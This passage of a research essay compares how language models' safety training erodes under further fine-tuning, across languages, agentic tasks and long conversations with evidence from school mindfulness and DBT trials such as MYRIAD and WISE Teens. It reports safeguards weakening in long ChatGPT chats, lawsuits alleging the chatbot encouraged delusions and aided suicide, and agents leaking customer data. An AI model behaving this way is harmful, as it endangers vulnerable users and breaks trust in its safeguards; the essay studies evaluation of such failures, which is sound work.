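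Nikkumbh's team checked their automatic judge against people and found that fine-tuning had made the model less safe in Korean, but by less than the judge's score suggested. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which answers came from the fine-tuned model, each found an increase in unsafe answers, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. One of the researchers read some of the same model's answers under the same conditions and found no clear increase. The judge also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless questions, so it was reacting partly to a change in style.

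### Why careful action might outlast refusal

Plaut's measure compares a model with one that never had the safety training, whereas studies of refusals usually report the change from before fine-tuning to after. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement. Hsiung's team also trained versions with no safety examples, so Plaut's measure can be applied to their data. By that measure, models trained on the full set of about 7,800 safety examples kept between 29% and 50% of the safety gain after harmless training, well below 84%. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but the gap is large.

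Similarity between the two rounds of training doesn't explain it either. Plaut used the same 72 tasks for safety and for helpfulness, which by Hsiung's reasoning should have been close to the worst case. Tool use doesn't explain it, because Plaut cites other studies in which further training made models with tools more willing to carry out harmful requests.

A more promising explanation is the kind of behavior the models had to preserve. A harmless training set usually contains only willing answers, so a model trained on it can learn to answer every request and stop refusing. Careful work conflicts less with helpfulness. For example, reading a patient's records before changing a dose is both safer and more useful than guessing. Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap in this way, though the steady trade-off in the same experiment shows that the overlap is incomplete.

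The training methods also differed. Fine-tuning for a new task generally trains a model to imitate sample answers. Direct preference optimisation compares two answers and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, which in the second round was the model that had just learned to be safe. Plaut points out that the same penalty didn't prevent a large change in the first round. The penalty could still have helped to protect the result of that round. A fair test would teach one model both refusals and careful habits, then train copies of it further by each method and measure both kinds of safety, with people checking a sample of the answers.

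### Refreshers

Developers can reduce the erosion by mixing safety examples into the later training. When Hsiung's team made safety examples 3% of the chat-summary data, the rate of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model with the full safety training fell from 30% to 3%, and its summaries were as good as before. The same share lowered the rate only from 32% to 22% when the later training used a broad collection of everyday instructions.

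Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 of the original model's refusals to use as reminders and put five copies of each into the harmless training data. This reduced the damage in Korean more than a complex method that adjusts each training step to protect safety, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

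## Evidence from wide use in schools and in released AI systems

The Becoming a Man program did not reliably repeat its early success when it spread to more schools, so good results in a first trial may not hold in ordinary use. Two large studies tested emotional-skills lessons in conditions closer to ordinary use, with whole classes and pupils who had not asked to take part. A released language model is also used outside the conditions its developer chose, because people write to it in many languages, give it tools and may talk to it for months.

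### Mindfulness lessons in British schools

Mindfulness means noticing one's thoughts, feelings and surroundings with curiosity and kindness. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) report the My Resilience in Adolescence (MYRIAD) trial in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*. They randomly assigned 85 British secondary schools to teach a mindfulness course or to continue their usual social and emotional lessons. One school withdrew, leaving 84 schools and 8,376 pupils with an average age of 12.

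The course had ten lessons of 30 to 50 minutes. Before teaching it, teachers took an eight-week mindfulness course and had four days of training. Pupils learned, for example, to pause and focus on their breathing, to notice where in the body they felt stress, and to picture their thoughts as buses passing by.

The main comparison came one year after the baseline measurements, which were taken just before the course. The two groups differed by 0.005 standard deviations in risk of depression and by 0.02 in both well-being and social, emotional and behavioural difficulties. The confidence intervals make a difference of more than 0.07 in either direction unlikely, and the team had designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.2. But the comparison schools also taught social and emotional skills, and in 23% of the mindfulness classes the new course replaced lessons of that kind. In those classes,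 finding no difference could mean that the two courses were equally useful.

Five of the 28 secondary outcomes did differ, all of them worse in the mindfulness group. Right after the course, these pupils reported slightly more hyperactivity and inattention, more symptoms of panic and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and weaker mindfulness skills. At one year the difference in hyperactivity remained, and teachers also rated them as having slightly more emotional symptoms.

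Kuyken and colleagues measured 31 outcomes at two times, making 62 comparisons. Chance alone would make about three significant, with some favouring each group. Six were significant, counting hyperactivity twice, and all six favoured the untaught pupils. But many of the measures overlap, because an anxious pupil will score high on several, so this is much weaker evidence than six independent results.

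Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022), in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, found that pupils whose mindfulness and self-control improved tended to have better mental health a year later, but that the course in the MYRIAD trial hardly improved either. Pupils can't carry over skills they haven't learned, so the trial is mainly evidence that the course failed to teach them. It leaves open whether pupils who had learned the skills would have used them elsewhere. However, pupils rated themselves in a questionnaire, so the lessons may only have made them judge themselves more harshly, as van de Sande suspected had happened with Skills4Life.

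Montero-Marin's team also looked separately at pupils who were already at high risk of mental health problems. In this group, the taught pupils' depression scores at one year were 1.47 points higher than the untaught pupils', or about 0.12 standard deviations using the spread among all pupils. Their well-being was about 0.09 standard deviations lower. The team considers these differences too small to matter clinically, and warns that it ran so many tests that chance could explain the number of significant results.

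*Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Jones, Ball and colleagues, 2026) followed the pupils for at least two years. The early disadvantages had disappeared, and the groups still differed little in depression or behaviour. In the larger of the trial's two intakes, well-being was about 0.1 standard deviations higher in the mindfulness schools. But the pandemic delayed that follow-up and reduced it to 42% of the pupils, and the gain was not statistically significant when the analysis included only complete data.

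### WISE Teens in Australia

WISE Teens is an eight-lesson course, based on dialectical behaviour therapy, that teaches several ways to cope with strong emotions and get on with other people. In *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention*, Harvey, White and colleagues (2023) compared 563 pupils who took the course with 508 who had their usual class. The usual class was health and physical education, with topics such as nutrition and online safety, according to The Mental Elf's review of the study, *Universal DBT intervention in schools*.

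| | MYRIAD | WISE Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 84 in the UK, after one withdrew | 4 in Australia |
| Pupils | 8,376 | 1,071 |
| Assignment | Schools, at random | Classes, not at random |
| Depression straight after the course | No clear difference | 0.22 standard deviations worse |
| Anxiety straight after the course | No clear difference in the total score | 0.28 standard deviations worse |
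| Later results | No difference in the three main outcomes at one year | Most differences gone at six months, but relationships with parents still worse |
| Practice at home | 15% to 25% did each exercise at least weekly | About 30% practised regularly |

The lasting difference was in relationships with mothers (0.16 standard deviations) and fathers (0.17). Classroom teaching can evidently affect students at home in ways the teacher did not want.

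The results look worse than MYRIAD's, but the design was weaker. According to The Mental Elf, timetables and exams made random assignment impractical, so pupils were placed in the taught or untaught group by school year. One group was significantly older. The researchers adjusted for age, but they couldn't adjust for everything else that differs between school years. For example, an exam in the week of the questionnaire could by itself raise anxiety. Nearly all the pupils also lived in well-off areas. The *WISE Teens* entry in the Prevention Services Clearinghouse, an American government review of evidence, gives the study a low rating, the bottom grade.

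### Why the lessons may have failed

Lack of practice is an obvious possible explanation. MYRIAD pupils attended nine of the ten lessons on average, but Montero-Marin, Hinze and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Adolescents Like School-Based Mindfulness Training?* that the average pupil tried each exercise outside lessons only about once during the course. A third never tried the breathing exercise, and more than half never meditated in bed to help them sleep.

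In the Australian study, pupils who practised more generally had better outcomes. That could mean that practice works, or that calmer pupils find it easier to practise. In the 2022 analysis of MYRIAD, home practice did not predict any main outcome at one year, but this adds little evidence against practice beyond the main finding. Like the estimates for boys who attended Becoming a Man, the analysis divides the difference between the groups, here by the amount of practice, so when the difference is close to zero, the result will be too. A better test would randomly choose some classes to practise for a few minutes every school day.

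Weak teaching is a less convincing explanation. Observers found that MYRIAD teachers covered 83% of the curriculum and rated their skill at 3.8 out of 6, which Montero-Marin's team describes as the level of an advanced beginner. Pupils practised more when the teaching was better, so more expert teachers might have achieved more. But even if the teachers' training was too short, few schools could expect to do better.

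The course may also have suited other pupils better. Mindfulness requires people to reflect on their own thinking, which 11-year-olds may find harder than older teenagers do. Montero-Marin and colleagues cite evidence that mindfulness training helps people in late adolescence who choose to take it, but MYRIAD pupils were taught it as part of their school timetable. Some found the lessons boring, and others disliked being prompted to notice difficult thoughts.

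That last complaint suggests a more troubling explanation, that lessons about distress can increase it. *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions* (Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews, 2025) describes several ways this might happen. Pupils asked to notice bad feelings may dwell on them, particularly if the course doesn't teach them well enough how to cope. Pupils who are already unwell may compare themselves with classmates who seem to be managing. Others may find it stressful to discuss their feelings in front of people whose opinion they worry about.

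A more hopeful possibility is that the lessons only made pupils more honest or more accurate on questionnaires. This would explain higher self-reported anxiety, but would explain less well why MYRIAD teachers noticed more emotional symptoms at one year. The teachers' reports don't rule it out, though, because a pupil who has learned to talk about sadness may look sadder to a teacher without feeling any worse. Foulkes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly tested these mechanisms.

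### The dispute over teaching whole classes

The psychologists Andrews and Foulkes argued in *Where to next for universal school-based mental health interventions?* (2025) that schools should replace therapy-based lessons for whole classes with more targeted help. They later stressed, in *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school-based mental health interventions* (2026), that this did not apply to social and emotional learning in general. Bonell, Rose-Clarke and colleagues made the opposing case in *Avoiding erroneous decisions* (2026). Two of those colleagues, Willem Kuyken and Mark Greenberg, also worked on MYRIAD.

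One dispute is about how often lessons do harm. Foulkes and colleagues cite a review in which 10 of 112 courses based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy had at least one negative result. Among the 15 courses with high-quality studies, five did. Bonell and colleagues reply that chance could produce this many. Their argument depends on how many outcomes each study measured. If a course has no effect, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful, so for n independent outcomes:

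chance of at least one harmful result = 1 − (1 − 0.025)ⁿ

A trial of harmless lessons has about a 10% chance of reporting some harm if it measures four outcomes, and a 33% chance if it measures 16. Overlap between outcomes would lower these figures. Good trials often measure many outcomes, as MYRIAD did, so a higher share of them could report some harm even if the lessons were harmless. Counting studies with any bad result is therefore a poor way to measure harm.

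Bonell and colleagues would rather pool the effects on each outcome. Hayes, Deniz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal, school-based, interventions to improve emotional outcomes in children and young people* and found average improvements of 0.09 standard deviations in anxiety and 0.11 in depression. Lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy reduced anxiety more than mindfulness did. Andrews and Foulkes point out that only 9 of the 71 studies were of high quality and that there were signs of publication bias.

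The defenders also argue that a tiny average benefit can help many people when every pupil takes part. Suppose that depression scores follow a bell curve and 10% of pupils are above the level that causes concern. Lowering everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 8.4%, or 16 fewer pupils in every thousand. Andrews and Foulkes reply that Bonell's team took its long-term figures, 0.10 for depression and 0.11 for anxiety, from an average that included targeted programmes. For whole-class programmes alone, the figures were 0.07 and 0.09, and neither could be distinguished from zero. By the same arithmetic, a harmful programme that raised everyone's score by 0.10 would put about 19 more pupils in every thousand above that level.

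The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Bonell and colleagues accept that lessons meant to raise awareness of mental illness might worsen pupils' mental health, and cite two English trials in which such lessons increased emotional difficulties a year later. The MYRIAD and WISE Teens researchers don't recommend either course in its present form for whole classes of young adolescents. The two sides still disagree about whether these failures should be treated as evidence against other whole-class lessons.

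Birrell, Grummitt and colleagues (2025), in an article also called *Where to next for universal school-based mental health interventions?*, argue that disappointing trials in rich countries do not discredit the whole approach. Foulkes and colleagues themselves cite a success in Bihar, India, where lay counsellors ran a whole-school health programme. Depressive symptoms, bullying and violence fell substantially, and the effects lasted through two years of follow-up. The programme also improved the atmosphere of the schools, so pupils did not have to rely only on exercises they remembered.

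### Released models in other languages and jobs

Hawkins's and Nikkumbh's experiments showed that testing only in English can miss unsafe behaviour in other languages. Governments have started testing models together in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes one such exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The paper is from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

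*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes tests of AI safeguards in ten languages. Offices from eight countries and the European Union took part, and Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language. The participants wanted to find out whether safeguards hold across languages and kinds of harm, develop a shared testing method, and see how well a language model judges the answers compared with people.

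The check on the judge is essential, because a judge that is worse in one language can make the tested model look worse there:

measured unsafe rate = true rate × share of unsafe answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged

Suppose a model answers unsafely 5% of the time in both English and Malay, and the judge catches every unsafe answer. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 8% in Malay, the measured rates will be about 6% and 13%. The model would seem to answer unsafely about twice as often in Malay, although the true rate is the same in both languages.

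*IndicSafe* (2026) covers more languages with less detail on each. Its researchers gave ten models 6,000 prompts each in 12 South Asian languages, written in their native scripts with no hint to translate. This is closer to real use than an English test, but each reply was limited to 200 tokens. Many models split South Asian scripts into more tokens than English, so the limit could cut off a reply before its warning or its most harmful part. The researchers also reached the models through developers' interfaces, without the extra filters a finished app may have.

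Rewording a prompt, like translating it, affects whether safety training carries over. A study at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics found that safety training was highly specific to format.

The same government network has also tested models as agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the test subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These tests are harder to score than a conversation. An agent might decline to reveal a customer's address and then paste it into an email to a supplier, so a tester has to examine its actions as well as its replies. An agent that can't find the address will also leak nothing, and could look safe because it is incompetent. Plaut's 19 models scored poorly on careful tool use even before any further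 training, so good scores in chat can't replace these tests.

### When conversations grow long

In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. It gave the example that ChatGPT might direct a suicidal user to a helpline at first but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

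This could be a failure of transfer. A model's input includes the whole conversation so far, with its own replies, so the hundredth message appears in a very different context from the first. If most of the model's safety training examples were short, a long conversation is out of distribution even when the user's latest message is familiar.

However, long conversations would contain more failures even if safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 10 replies has about a 1% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, and a conversation with 200 replies has about an 18% chance. To show that length itself weakens safeguards, a researcher would have to compare the model's replies to the same message early and late in a conversation. Tests built from real conversations could help, because the researcher can replay a user's message with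 all or only part of the earlier exchange. The comparison would still be imperfect, since removing earlier messages can change what the last one means.

In September 2025, after its statement, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer. In October it reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in a set of challenging long conversations. OpenAI had chosen scenarios in which failure was likely, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary long conversations go wrong. OpenAI also wrote the standard for a good reply, and a model can meet it without helping the person.

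Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

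If the conversations in such a lawsuit are authentic, they can prove that a safeguard failed with a real person, which no staged test can do. They can't show how often this happens, because people sue over the worst cases. They also can't show by themselves that the chatbot caused what followed. A crisis may lead people to talk to it for longer, and some would have come to harm without it.

MYRIAD could rule out a large benefit or harm on its main outcomes because 41 schools carried on as usual for comparison. A developer could make a similar comparison by giving a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks before the rest. Delaying a safeguard that probably works would be hard to defend when lives may depend on it. But developers, like schools, can be wrong about what will help, and a harmful change would be harder to detect if every user received it at once.
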